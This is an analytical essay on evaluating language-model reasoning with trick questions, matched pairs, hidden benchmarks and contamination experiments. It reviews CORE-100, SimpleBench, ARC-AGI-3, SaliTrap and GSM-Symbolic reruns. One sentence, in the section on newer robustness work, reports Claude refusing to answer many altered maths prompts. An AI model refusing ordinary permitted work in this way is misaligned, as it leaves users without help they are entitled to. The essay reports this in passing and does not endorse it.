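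A model could also learn from altered riddles to assume that every riddle has been altered. It would then take real riddles literally and miss their tricks. The purported GPT-5 system prompt could have caused the same mistake. Such a model would do well on a test made up only of altered riddles. Fascendini and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring both versions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 96.0% of the real riddles and 86.0% of the altered ones correctly. Neither reciting famous answers nor taking everything literally could produce both scores, so they are good evidence that the model can tell the two kinds of riddle apart, at least among these 30 pairs. The pairs are now on GitHub too, so the same scores from a later model would be less convincing.

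## Matched pairs: does the answer change when the deciding fact changes?

A model that recommends driving to the car wash may have inferred that the car has to be there, or it may tend to choose driving regardless. Both lead to the right answer on the original question, so telling them apart requires a version where driving is wrong, such as the one about buying a gift card. A model that has learned to answer "drive" whenever someone mentions a car wash will get that version wrong.

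Researchers call two questions a minimal pair if they differ in one small detail that reverses the correct answer. Altered riddles also change a deciding detail, but they need a famous original for the model to fall back on, whereas researchers can write minimal pairs about situations that nobody has discussed online.

### Selectivity and balanced accuracy

Li and colleagues built a score from this idea. Let pA be how often a model gives the answer that respects the constraint, such as driving, when the constraint applies. Let pR be how often it gives that same answer when the constraint doesn't apply. Selectivity is the difference:

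S = pA − pR

The model's accuracy is pA on the first kind of question and 1 − pR on the second. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, (pA + 1 − pR)/2, or (1 + S)/2. For a model that always says "drive", pA and pR are both 1, so selectivity (S) is 0 and balanced accuracy is 0.5, no better than tossing a coin. The same model would score 100% on a test that asked only about washing the car.

In July 2026 they applied the score to CORE-100, a set of 100 everyday scenarios. In each one, a cue such as a short distance or a low price favours one action, but an unstated fact rules it out. For example, something may have to be at the destination, the load may be too heavy to carry, or the shop may not offer the service. Ten models answered each question seven times, choosing between two actions.

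When the constraint applied, Claude Opus 4.6 respected it every time, so its pA was 1.00. When the constraint didn't apply, the model still acted as if it did 18% of the time, so its pR was 0.18. This gives a selectivity of 0.82 and a balanced accuracy of 0.91. Ordinary accuracy counts only the questions where the constraint applies, so it overstates the model's performance by 0.09 compared with balanced accuracy.

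| | pA | pR | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Human raters | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.71 |

The models rank differently on balanced accuracy than on ordinary accuracy. Opus 4.6 is first of the ten on ordinary accuracy but fourth on balanced accuracy. GPT-5.4 beats GPT-OSS-120B on ordinary accuracy, but its balanced accuracy is 0.11 lower than its ordinary accuracy, which puts it slightly below GPT-OSS-120B.

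DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as the human raters, but the human figure is probably too high. Li and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least four of its five raters chose the expected action in each version, then calculated the human score from those same ratings. New raters would probably agree with the answer key less often.

Chance explains little of Opus 4.6's over-activation. CORE-100 also includes two other versions of each scenario, and Opus 4.6 answered 95% of the resulting 400 questions correctly all seven times. Relaxing the standard to five out of seven doesn't raise this figure, so the model got each of the remaining questions wrong at least three times.

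When models failed, they nearly always gave the same answer to both versions of a scenario, as one would expect if they have a default for each scenario. Taking each model's most common answer to each question gives 1,000 combinations of model and scenario. In 720 of them, the answer changed correctly with the deciding fact. In 216, the model kept the constraint-respecting answer when it was no longer needed, and in 62 it ignored the constraint in both versions. Of the remaining two, the model got both versions wrong in one and had no stable answer in the other. If mistakes in the two versions were unrelated, Llama 4 Scout alone should have got both wrong in about eight scenarios.

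Pairs are not always this informative. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), which tested models on edited reviews and hate speech, found that the share of pairs with both answers right was almost exactly the product of the two separate accuracies. For one DeepSeek model, the share was 87.7% and the product 87.9%. A joint score can therefore add little to the two separate accuracies, and most of the benefit of using pairs comes from asking the second question.

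### Why the gift card makes a poor test item

CORE-100 replaced the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), an earlier set by the same group. HOB has 500 prompts, including 141 with the constraint removed. One of its pairs is about the car wash. In the first version, the user needs to get the car washed before a road trip, and the car wash is five minutes from their apartment. In the second, they need a gift card from the counter for a friend's birthday.

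These versions differ in more than the deciding fact. The road trip is gone, a friend has been added, and the user has a different goal. If a model's answer changes, any of these differences could be the reason. The paired versions in HOB differed in length by ten words on average, and only four of the 100 pairs that Li and colleagues checked met the standard they later set for CORE-100. That standard requires both versions to have the same goal and to differ in length by at most two words. Changing the question to say that the car is already at the car wash would come closer to meeting it.

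The two kinds of error also differ in seriousness. Walking to have the car washed defeats the purpose of the trip, while driving five minutes for a gift card only wastes some petrol. Marking "walk" as the correct answer to the gift-card question therefore relies on a preference, and needs evidence that people share it. CORE-100's raters provided that evidence, but HOB had none.

The car wash scenario failed this check, even after a rewrite, and is not in CORE-100. Li and colleagues don't say what the raters disliked about it. But only 71.5% of the people in Opper's survey chose driving. If CORE-100's raters had split the same way, a panel of five would have rejected the question 44% of the time.

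Better pairs seem to have reduced the estimate of over-activation. Opus 4.6 got 37% of the constraint-removed questions wrong on HOB, twice its error rate on CORE-100. The two sets contain different scenarios and use different scoring, so it's unclear how much of the difference is due to the pairs.

An early version of *The Model Says Walk* also misinterpreted the HOB results for GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, which did better when the constraint was absent than when it was present. It described this as consistent with genuine reasoning, but a model that leans towards the tempting action would produce the same pattern, because that action is correct without the constraint. A follow-up on the inner workings of two models, *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026), reclassified both GPT-OSS models as failing to apply the constraint when it matters.

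### Could the pairs have leaked?

Li and colleagues wrote the HOB scenarios themselves and searched for their text in public indexes of Common Crawl and The Pile, two large collections of web and other text. They found no exact copies and said the car wash question was the only item that had already appeared on the web. They wrote that they had used that question only in their separate case study, but HOB also contains the car wash pair.

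Their search gives some reassurance about copying but not about paraphrases, and developers also train on text outside these collections. Paired scoring gives some further protection. A model that had learned to answer "drive" from web discussion would do so more often in both versions, so pA and pR would both rise and selectivity would hardly change. Only training material that covered both versions, or explained why the fact matters, could raise selectivity much.

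The main limit on applying CORE-100 to the car wash question is that models' accuracy varies widely between kinds of constraint. When the constraint applied, GPT-5.4 was always right in four of the five categories, but only 47% of the time in the fifth, the 16 scenarios where something had to be at the destination. The car wash question belongs to this category, which was the hardest for most of the models, though Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors in it.

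### Washing the car or getting coffee

The distance experiment on seven open-weight models is also a matched comparison, between a trip to a car wash and a trip to a coffee shop. At each distance Li and colleagues calculated a score,

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to each word as its final answer. A positive score favours walking.

At 10 metres, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.9 for the coffee shop and −1.6 for the car wash, so it correctly favoured driving to the car wash. But it treated the car wash as only one consideration to weigh against the distance. If its initial preference for walking had been stronger, the same shift towards driving would not have been enough to correct its answer.

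An early version of the paper shows this happening with Qwen3.5-27B too. The car wash lowered its score by 13.4 on average across the distances, which multiplies the odds of driving by more than 600,000. Yet at 10 metres the model still favoured walking by 11 to 1. Qwen3.5-27B gave the requirement much more weight than GPT-OSS-120B did, but someone who looked only at the answers would conclude that only GPT-OSS-120B understood it.

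CORE-100 supports the view that GPT-OSS-120B's success was fragile. In scenarios where something had to be at the destination, the model was right only 48% of the time.

The early version also reports a test that replaced parts of the question. Changing the distance moved the score 8.7 to 38 times as much as changing the stated goal, depending on the model. This test may understate how much the goal matters, since the words "car wash" can remain elsewhere in the question after the goal is replaced, and the comparison with coffee found a much larger effect.

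Models can treat some facts as decisive. When the errand was carrying a sofa home, four of six models answered correctly however short the distance was. Five of six correctly avoided a copy shop for certified legal documents, whatever the price difference. Perhaps people write more often about sofas being too heavy than about cars having to be at car washes, but we can't tell from either result why these cases are easier.

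### Prompts that seemed to fix the problem

If a tester asks only about washing the car, a prompt that just makes the model say "drive" more often will look like a fix. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, all 100 correct answers Jo got with the four-part instruction alone mentioned that the car had to be there, so the instruction probably didn't simply favour driving. But Jo never asked about a matching trip that didn't need the car, such as going to buy a gift card, so we don't know whether the model would have recommended walking.

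The instruction doesn't work on every model either. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) gave it to Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, which recommended walking in every run, with or without its reasoning mode. Without a system prompt, the model was wrong 85% of the time.

In Jo's first attempt at this experiment, reasoning seemed to help, with an error rate of only 45% under one prompt. Jo then read the runs that gave no answer and found that most had reached the length limit before the reasoning finished. With a higher limit, the reasoning mode was wrong in 85% to 100% of runs, depending on the prompt.

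Li and colleagues tested a prompt telling the model to list the conditions necessary for the goal before answering. It raised the share of HOB questions that Llama 4 Scout got right ten times out of ten from 51% to 58%, but not by making the model better at noticing constraints. Where the constraint applied, the share fell from 67% to 57%. The overall gain came from questions where the constraint didn't apply, on which the share rose from 28% to 58% because the model less often assumed a constraint that wasn't there.

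GPT-5.4 improved by more than ten points on both types, which looks like a real gain in selectivity. The gain didn't carry over to CORE-100, where the same prompt left accuracy unchanged when the constraint applied and raised over-activation by five points.

Three prompts were each tested on four models using CORE-100, making 12 tests. The prompts told the model to think step by step, to list the necessary conditions, or to break the goal into steps. After correction for the number of tests, the only clear gain in selectivity was 0.04, for DeepSeek R1 when told to break the goal into steps. A fourth prompt, which told the model to imagine that the most prominent thing in the question was unavailable, raised DeepSeek R1's over-activation rate by 31 percentage points.

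The effects were small partly because some models had no room to improve. Opus 4.6 already respected every constraint, so a prompt could help it only by reducing over-activation, and an instruction to look for requirements is badly suited to that. Weaker models seem to have trouble recalling the relevant fact. When the question stated that fact, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose by about five points and Llama 4 Scout's by 16, while adding an irrelevant clause of the same length made almost no difference.

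In the follow-up, Li, Krishnan and Padman found much worse side effects. On an earlier set of pairs, every prompt widened the gap between accuracy with and without the constraint, by 0.28 to 0.65 depending on the model. They argue that the prompts work by making the model mention a prerequisite, which it then follows whether or not it applies. This is plausible, but effects this large didn't appear on CORE-100, except for DeepSeek R1 with the fourth prompt.

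The scoring may be partly responsible. HOB used another model to judge the answers, whereas CORE-100 used fixed answer choices that a simple program could score. To test this kind of judging, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade some CORE-100 answers. On 120 answers to questions without the constraint, it agreed with the program only 25 times when its instructions described the constraint as though it still applied, but all 120 times when the instructions were neutral. A judge with the misleading instructions would report severe over-activation in a model that had none. The follow-up may not have had this problem, but the CORE-100 results are safer to rely on.

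### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

Instead of changing the deciding fact, a tester can change details that should not affect the method. Nezhurina et al. did this with a question they call the Alice in Wonderland problem, in which the model is told how many brothers and sisters Alice has and must work out how many sisters her brother has. Alice is also his sister, so the answer is one more than the number of her sisters, and the number of brothers is irrelevant.

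The researchers tried four combinations of small numbers, with at least 30 attempts at each. GPT-4 was right almost every time with one combination and wrong almost every time with another. On average, GPT-4o was right 59% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%, and most other models were below 40%. The main result, which these averages hide, is that a model could look reliable or hopeless depending on which numbers the tester chose.

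Three easier questions about the same family help rule out other explanations for the failures: how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total. Models that had failed the original question did well on these, whatever the numbers. The answer to the last question, like the original's, is the number of Alice's sisters plus one. The models could therefore do the addition and identify Alice as a girl, but they often left her out when asked how many sisters her brother has.

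Wrong methods can also produce right answers by accident. If the puzzle has four brothers and three sisters, a model that wrongly reports the number of brothers still gives the right answer, four. Nezhurina et al. found accidents like this among the weaker models and corrected for them by reading the answers. For the better models, they report that correct answers usually came with correct reasoning.

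They published the problem in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released that June, solved nearly all the original versions, and also a version with Bob in place of Alice. It did badly on a very similar, still unpublished problem featuring both Alice and Bob. The researchers suspect that the original had leaked into Claude's training data. To see whether leakage could produce this pattern, they trained the small model Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original problem. It then solved nearly all the original and Bob versions, up from almost none, but still failed the problem with both names.

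Leakage could explain Claude's results, but the match, though striking, doesn't prove that it does. A month is a short time for a new problem to get into a model's training, and Claude may have learned the method from similar puzzles already in circulation. Either way, it had evidently learned a template that worked with different numbers and a changed name, but not with a slightly different family.

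Nezhurina et al. tested reasoning models on related problems that they thought less likely to have leaked, including one in which friends replace the siblings. DeepSeek-R1 was right 59% of the time and o1-mini 53%, while the largest models without a reasoning mode stayed below 20% on average across the related problems. Changing the numbers still caused large swings in accuracy for most of the reasoning models. Two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o3-mini, did much better and varied little, though the researchers couldn't rule out that the problems were in their training data.

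A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning solved 94% of a set of competition maths problems but only 0.3% of the problems about friends. A score that low suggests that it consistently misread the question in the same way, since random mistakes would leave some answers correct. Nezhurina et al. likewise found that models' wrong answers tended to cluster on particular numbers, so taking a majority vote over many attempts wouldn't help.

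These experiments used only four to six combinations of numbers per problem, as the researchers acknowledge, and the models date from early 2025 or before. The results are good evidence that those models could answer one version of a question correctly and fail the next, but they can't establish how often current models do this.

### Changed numbers and irrelevant remarks

The best-known experiment of this kind is Apple's *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which took 100 school maths problems from a public test and made 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. It tested 25 models and reported that accuracy generally fell on the new versions. A harder variation added a remark that was supposed to be irrelevant, which lowered accuracy by up to 65 percentage points. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. Many people have since cited the paper as proof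 that language models match patterns instead of reasoning.

Both findings now look weaker. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the changed-number test on 20 of the open-weight models. After accounting for the fact that 50 versions of one problem are not 50 independent problems, they found a statistically significant change in only eight models. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, so some of the lost accuracy could come from harder arithmetic rather than from having memorised the originals. For five of the eight models, the effect was no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats.

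A non-significant result doesn't rule out an effect, and 100 original problems are too few to detect a small one. But the evidence doesn't support the general claim that changing the numbers makes every model do worse.

A different problem is that remarks meant to be irrelevant may not be. In March 2026, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its own remarks, so Opus 4.6 wrote new ones, of which 945 were usable. Accuracy fell about as much as in the original paper. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each remark was irrelevant and approved only 117.

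One rejected remark says that three of a basketball player's baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which affects how many points he scored. Another gives the same item's price from the month before. A model that adjusts its calculation after reading such a remark may be making a sensible guess about what the user wants. An approved remark, by contrast, mentions a bulk discount on orders of 50 or more when the question is about a smaller order. On the 117 approved questions, accuracy fell by zero to two percentage points, too little to distinguish from no change.

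According to *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, the original findings no longer describe the best current models. Its data also suggest that Apple's paper overstated the weakness even in 2024, if Apple's remarks resembled the new ones. The rerun used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was current when Apple's paper came out. That model's drop also disappeared once the doubtful remarks were removed, which newer training can't explain.

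However, Apple's remarks may have been clearer, and nobody outside the company can check. Using a model to select remarks also favours those that models find easy to dismiss. When Opus 4.6 did the checking instead, it approved 36% of them and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero, so the result depends less on one strict filter. With only 117 questions, though, the test could miss a drop of three or four points.

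Newer work also finds the best models fairly robust to other kinds of change. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 mechanical changes to the text of competition maths problems. The leading models mostly handled them, although Claude refused to answer many of the altered prompts. Open-weight reasoning models failed in various ways.

### The same answers from different computations

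Pairs show whether a model's answer follows the deciding fact, but not what happens inside the model, and two models with similar scores can work differently. On HOB, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B had balanced accuracies of 78% and 81%. Li, Krishnan and Padman found that a simple classifier could use each model's internal numbers to tell whether the constraint applied, with 94.5% accuracy for Qwen3-14B and 88% for GPT-OSS-20B. The internal numbers of both models apparently contained this information even on questions the models got wrong.

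The classifier learned to separate prompts with a constraint from prompts without one. If the two kinds differed in wording, as HOB's did, it may have relied on the wording rather than the constraint.

A second experiment tested whether the information affected the answer. The researchers ran each model on a prompt that stated the constraint outright, copied some of the internal numbers, and inserted them while the model was processing the ordinary question. In Qwen3-14B this multiplied the odds of the right answer by about 600. It had little effect on questions without the constraint, so the copied numbers can't simply have pushed the model toward one particular answer. In GPT-OSS-20B the same insertion had almost no effect. Evidently the first model could use the information once it was supplied in the right form, while the second either didn't use it or needed it inserted somewhere else.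 The models' answers to the matched pairs would not have shown this difference.

Jo's experiment on Qwen3-8B raises a similar possibility about correct answers. Jo used a second model, trained to answer questions about another model's internal numbers, to predict whether Qwen would say "walk" or "drive". Just before Qwen answered, the second model predicted "walk" in five of the six runs that ended in "drive". It predicted "walk" only 17% of the time on unrelated text, so it wasn't just biased towards "walk".

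Six runs are very few, and the method is sensitive to how the question is worded. Even when the internal numbers came from the answer itself, the second model identified "walk" in 11 of 16 runs if Jo asked it to choose between walking and driving, but in only two if Jo asked what the answer would be. If the result holds up, a model can lean towards "walk" until late in its reasoning, then override that preference and answer "drive". A paired test would score that answer the same as a "drive" the model had favoured from the start, even though a model that overrode its preference might go back to "walk" when it has to answer quickly.

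## Unpublished and newly written trick questions

A model can't have memorised the answer to a trick question that nobody has published. If a new model gets more unpublished questions right than its predecessor did, that is strong evidence of generalisation, and the strongest that outsiders can get just by asking questions.

Such a gain could be narrow, because the developer may have trained the new model on many similar questions. A narrow gain of this kind would still count as generalisation in Chollet's system-centric sense.

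### SimpleBench scores since 2024

SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* describes a test of over 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and misleading wording. Its makers keep most of the questions private. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* reports that the test has 213 questions with six options each, so random guessing would score about 17%. Each model answers every question five times, and its score is the average.

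| | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 version | 17.8% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 41.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 version | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 81.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 86.6% |
| Nine people | | 83.7% |

Fable 5 took first place from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 79.6%, according to Doroshenko. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) gives the latest scores, from the leaderboard as of 8 September. GPT-6 Astra Pro scored 86.5%, just behind Fable 5.1, and the ordinary GPT-6 Astra scored 83.6%.

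The best models now score about the same as the people. Fable 5.1's lead of 2.9 points is too small to show that it does better, because the human average has a margin of error of at least five points either way. That average comes from only 225 answers, 25 from each of nine participants, who may not be typical of people in general.

New versions didn't always do better. GPT-5 scored 56.7% and GPT-5.1 scored 53.2%, both at a high reasoning setting, and Aigazine reported only 45.8% for GPT-5.2. Two equally good models would rarely differ by 11 points on 213 questions. GPT-5.2 may have run with less reasoning, or OpenAI may have weakened this ability while improving others. SimpleBench had suggested the second explanation for GPT-4o's low score, saying it might come from optimising for maths and coding. Someone who retried only "strawberry" on each new version would have missed the fall.

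### Could the hidden questions have leaked?

An early version of the Simple Bench website described the questions as "fully private, preventing contamination". The project has since published a few as samples, and these may well be in training data, but they can't explain much of the 45-point rise in the best score since o1-preview. If ten of the 213 questions were public, memorising all ten would add at most five points.

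The other questions could leak through the tests. To test a company's model, SimpleBench normally has to send the questions to that company's API. Each test involves 1,065 prompts, all of which begin by describing the model as "an expert at reasoning", so the company could easily find them in its records. The records wouldn't include the correct answers, but the questions are easy enough for staff to work those out.

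The leaderboard provides some evidence that OpenAI didn't train on stored questions. By November 2025, OpenAI's models made up 16 of the 51 entries, twice as many as Google's, so OpenAI had had the most opportunities to collect the questions. Training on them should have raised its scores, but they fell from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, while Gemini 3 Pro took first place. This doesn't rule out leaks at other companies, or at OpenAI later.

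A developer can also prepare a model without the hidden questions, by training it on thousands of new ones that people or other models write in the same style. The model might then learn to distrust the obvious answer whenever it sees a short story followed by six options. SimpleBench's standard prompt already encourages this by telling the model that it always picks "the most realistic answer". People asking for everyday advice rarely add such a hint, so a model that scores well could still miss a trap in an ordinary request.

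### Hidden games in ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, believes that training on similar puzzles raised scores on its first two puzzle tests. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its third test, describes how a developer could do this training. A model invents new puzzles and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. If the model trained on millions of these puzzles, little in the hidden test would be truly new to it.

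The paper's evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation gave it puzzles as grids of numbers, without saying that the numbers stood for colours. In its written reasoning, the model still used the right colour for each number, such as green for 3. Its training data almost certainly included ARC puzzles, though Google may not have put them there deliberately.

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, consists of small games on a grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve the games on first sight. They aren't trick questions, but they are another case of models improving on hidden tasks. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The foundation tests commercial models on another 55, which it calls semi-private because the companies' APIs create a small risk of leakage. It keeps the last 55 fully private for a competition.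 It made the hidden games different from the public ones so that practice on the public games would help less.

Scores depend on how many moves a model needs compared with people. At launch, the best models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% on the semi-private games. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it saves. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) later reported 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the same setup.

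The test setup greatly affects scores. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with software that also preserved its earlier reasoning between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 also scored much higher when it could keep its reasoning. The test conditions therefore partly explain the low scores in March. But OpenAI's models improved from 0.2% to 70.3% without this help, so the newer ones must also be much better at the games.

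Leaks are an unlikely explanation too, because a company called Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.56% on the fully private games. Its system can run offline, so testing it doesn't require sending the games to an outside company. But Tufa Labs built the system for this test, so its score is evidence of skill at such games rather than of broad ability.

### New questions that models still fail

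Researchers have also written new trick questions that recent models often get wrong. The largest set is SaliTrap, 1,145 questions that Wu and colleagues published in July 2026. In one kind of question, someone plans to carry water with a slotted spoon. In another, they want to fuel a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Each question includes numbers that can lead the model to start calculating. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of the questions, GPT-5.5 in 45.5% and the weakest model in 8.8%.

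Wu and colleagues kept questions that a model had failed, so, as they acknowledge, these figures don't estimate how often models make such mistakes in everyday use. They tested each draft on a strong reasoning model. If the model fell for the trap and the draft read naturally, the draft could go into the final set. If the model spotted the trap, another model rewrote the draft to hide the problem better, and the first model tried again. They then kept up to five versions of each scenario, favouring those that had caused the worst failures.

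The scoring is also strict. A model fails if it recognises that the plan can't work but helps with it anyway, which Opus 4.7 did on 13.5% of the questions. Including those, it noticed the problem in at least 68% of them. When Wu and colleagues told two models to check first whether a task was feasible, both scored higher. SimpleBench gives models a similar hint, which is another reason its scores are higher.

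The filter makes even comparisons between versions uncertain. Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.6 by ten points on questions neither had seen. Some or all of that gap could come from the filter, which would have lowered Opus 4.6's score more if the model that screened the drafts had similar weaknesses to Opus 4.6.

For *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) wrote a smaller set of 100 questions, five for each of 20 kinds of mistake. One asks whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. Another asks whether someone whose internet connection is down should google the solution or call their provider. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with 80.3% in its reasoning mode.

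The most useful result for the dispute over fixes is that GPT-4o answered 39.7% of the questions correctly, while GPT-5.4, with its reasoning mode off, answered 70.7% correctly. Tang used no system prompt and gave no answer options, so practice on SimpleBench's format is a poor explanation for the gain. But some of the questions may not have been entirely new to the models, because Tang used published lists of AI failures to choose which kinds of mistake to test. The models did best on questions about exponential growth, and Tang thinks this may be because training data contains many classic examples.

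BrainBench also shows that a model can reliably answer one trick question and still get similar ones wrong. Opus 4.6 had a perfect score in Opper's car wash test, but it was right only 73% of the time on Tang's five questions of the same type, including the one about the rental car. GPT-4o never got any of the five right.

Tang didn't test the questions on people, so nobody has checked that they are as easy as intended, and some of the expected answers may be debatable. The number of attempts per question is also unclear, because the paper describes ten but its totals of 300 answers per model imply three.

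*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's test of how often models get an easy question right every time, used a much milder filter. The team wrote new questions in May and June 2026 and kept those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. Each question therefore had 20 chances to produce a wrong answer. If every model had a 95% chance of answering a question correctly on each try, the question would still have had a 64% chance of passing the filter.

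The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the resulting exam's 544 prompts correctly on single attempts. Most of the wrong answers involved reading images. Google DeepMind has published only about a fifth of the prompts. The filter is probably a large part of the reason for the contrast with SaliTrap, but it isn't the only reason, because Kelly and colleagues tested newer models than Wu and colleagues did. A low score on new trick questions means little unless we know how hard the researchers searched for failures.

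### How questions can look fixed when nothing has improved

Choosing questions because one model failed them can also make the next model look like an improvement when it is no better.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible trick questions, and model A fails 50 of them. People post those 50 online, and they become famous. Model B then comes out and also fails 50 of the 1,000, so it is exactly as accurate as A. If B's failures are unrelated to A's, B has a 5% chance of failing each famous question. It will therefore fail about 2.5 of the 50, and about 95% of the famous questions will look fixed to anyone who retries them.

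In reality, a question that misleads one model often misleads another. If B shares 40% of A's failures, it fails 20 of the famous questions, and 60% look fixed. In general, if q is the share of A's failures that B also fails,

share that looks fixed = 1 − q

| Share of A's failures that B also fails (q) | Famous questions B fails | Famous questions that look fixed | B's failures that nobody has posted yet |
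|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (unrelated failures) | 2.5 | 95% | 47.5 |
| 40% | 20 | 60% | 30 |
| 100% | 50 | 0% | 0 |

This problem is separate from the luck involved in asking a question only once. Even if each model in the example gave the same answer every time, the famous questions would still look fixed.

Real improvement adds to the effect. Suppose B fails only 25 of the 1,000 questions, including ten famous ones. Then 80% of the famous questions look fixed, but 60% looked fixed in the table's middle row with no improvement. Someone who took the whole 80% as progress would think that B had cut errors by four-fifths, when it had cut them by half.

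The remedy is to also run the old model on the questions that the new one fails. In the middle row, B answers 30 questions that A fails, but A also answers 30 that B fails, so neither is better. If B has halved its errors, the counts are 40 and 15. On the altered puzzles of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, o3 is clearly better than GPT-4o by this test, because GPT-4o solved hardly any that o3 missed.

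The same arithmetic applies to the argument between Alexander and Marcus over GPT-3. Old failures would keep disappearing and new ones would keep turning up even if models never improved. People would find and publicise model B's unposted failures, then model C would appear to fix most of them while failing other questions. The number of questions critics had to try before they found a failure would be more informative. They would need about 20 tries on average if a model failed 50 questions in 1,000, and about 100 if it failed ten in 1,000.

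### Do models fail the same questions?

How much of an apparent fix comes from selection depends on q, about which there is little published evidence. BrainBench shows that models can fail on the same questions far more often than chance would predict. If the eight models' errors had been independent, the expected number of questions that all eight got wrong would be about 0.007 (100 times the product of their error rates). Tang found three questions that no model answered correctly in any attempt, and ten that every model always got right, where independence would predict about half a question.

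The 95% figure is therefore probably much too high for models like these. But the eight were closely related, because they came from only two companies and two of them appeared twice, with and without a reasoning mode. Faulty questions would also produce shared failures, because every model would get them wrong.

Wu and colleagues measured how much two models' failures on SaliTrap overlapped by dividing the number of questions both models failed by the number that at least one failed. The weaker open-weight models overlapped most, while Opus 4.7 was the least similar to every other model. They suggest that weak models fail largely the same questions and that differences in training give models different blind spots.

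That may be right, but this measure rises automatically when models fail more often. Two models that each fail 90% of the questions for unrelated reasons will both fail 81% of them, and at least one will fail 99%, so their overlap is 82%. For two models that each fail half, the same calculation gives 33%. The differences Wu and colleagues found could therefore come partly from how often the models failed. The filter also favoured questions that another model had already failed, which could make failures look more widely shared than they are.

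Viral questions probably have a higher q than most, because a post is more likely to spread if it shows several chatbots making the same silly mistake. The car wash post did this, and most of the models in Opper's test never passed. When so many models fail the same question, a similar new model would probably fail it too, so a later success is harder to explain by selection than if only one chatbot had failed the question.

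On SimpleBench, being new was evidently not enough to raise a model's score. GPT-4.1, Llama 4 Maverick and Kimi K2, all released in 2025, scored only 26% to 28%, while the older GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro had scored 25% and 27%. This is a rough check on whether selection could explain the benchmark's rising scores. According to Epoch AI, its makers intended the questions to be difficult for the models of the time, so a new model with different weaknesses might have scored much higher without being any more capable.

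A reasoning mode doesn't seem to be enough either. On the SimpleBench leaderboard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 44.9% without one and 46.4% with one, perhaps because the standard prompt already tells models to think step by step. Fable 5.1's 86.6% must therefore come mostly from other changes in training, such as better general reasoning or practice on similar questions.

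## Training experiments that plant the answer or teach the skill

Researchers who train a model themselves can choose which questions go into its training data, and so measure how seeing a question affects the model's answers. Tests of a finished model can't separate better reasoning from practice on similar questions.

If a released model does better on trick questions that many websites discuss than on obscure ones, it may have learned the answers from those websites, or the widely discussed questions may just be easier. Comparing it with an older model doesn't show which explanation is right, because the developer will have changed much else between versions.

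Researchers can deal with the problem by choosing at random which questions to insert into the training text and how often. The inserted and omitted questions are then about equally hard on average, so a large difference in accuracy must come from the insertion. If the researchers also train a second model on the same text without the insertions, they can see whether the insertions changed the answers to other questions too.

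### Planting test questions in web text

*HUBBLE* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) did this for the whole of pretraining. The researchers trained eight main models, with either 1 billion or 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. For each combination, they trained one standard model and one on the same text with extra material inserted, including book passages, invented biographies and questions from public tests. They randomly assigned each item to appear up to 256 times or not at all. The inserted copies made up only 0.08% of the smaller training set.

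For the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy was enough to raise accuracy on inserted questions from three of the tests. The models had learned those particular answers, but on questions the researchers had left out from the same tests, they were generally no better than the standard models, apart from small gains on a test of factual knowledge and in some settings of another test.

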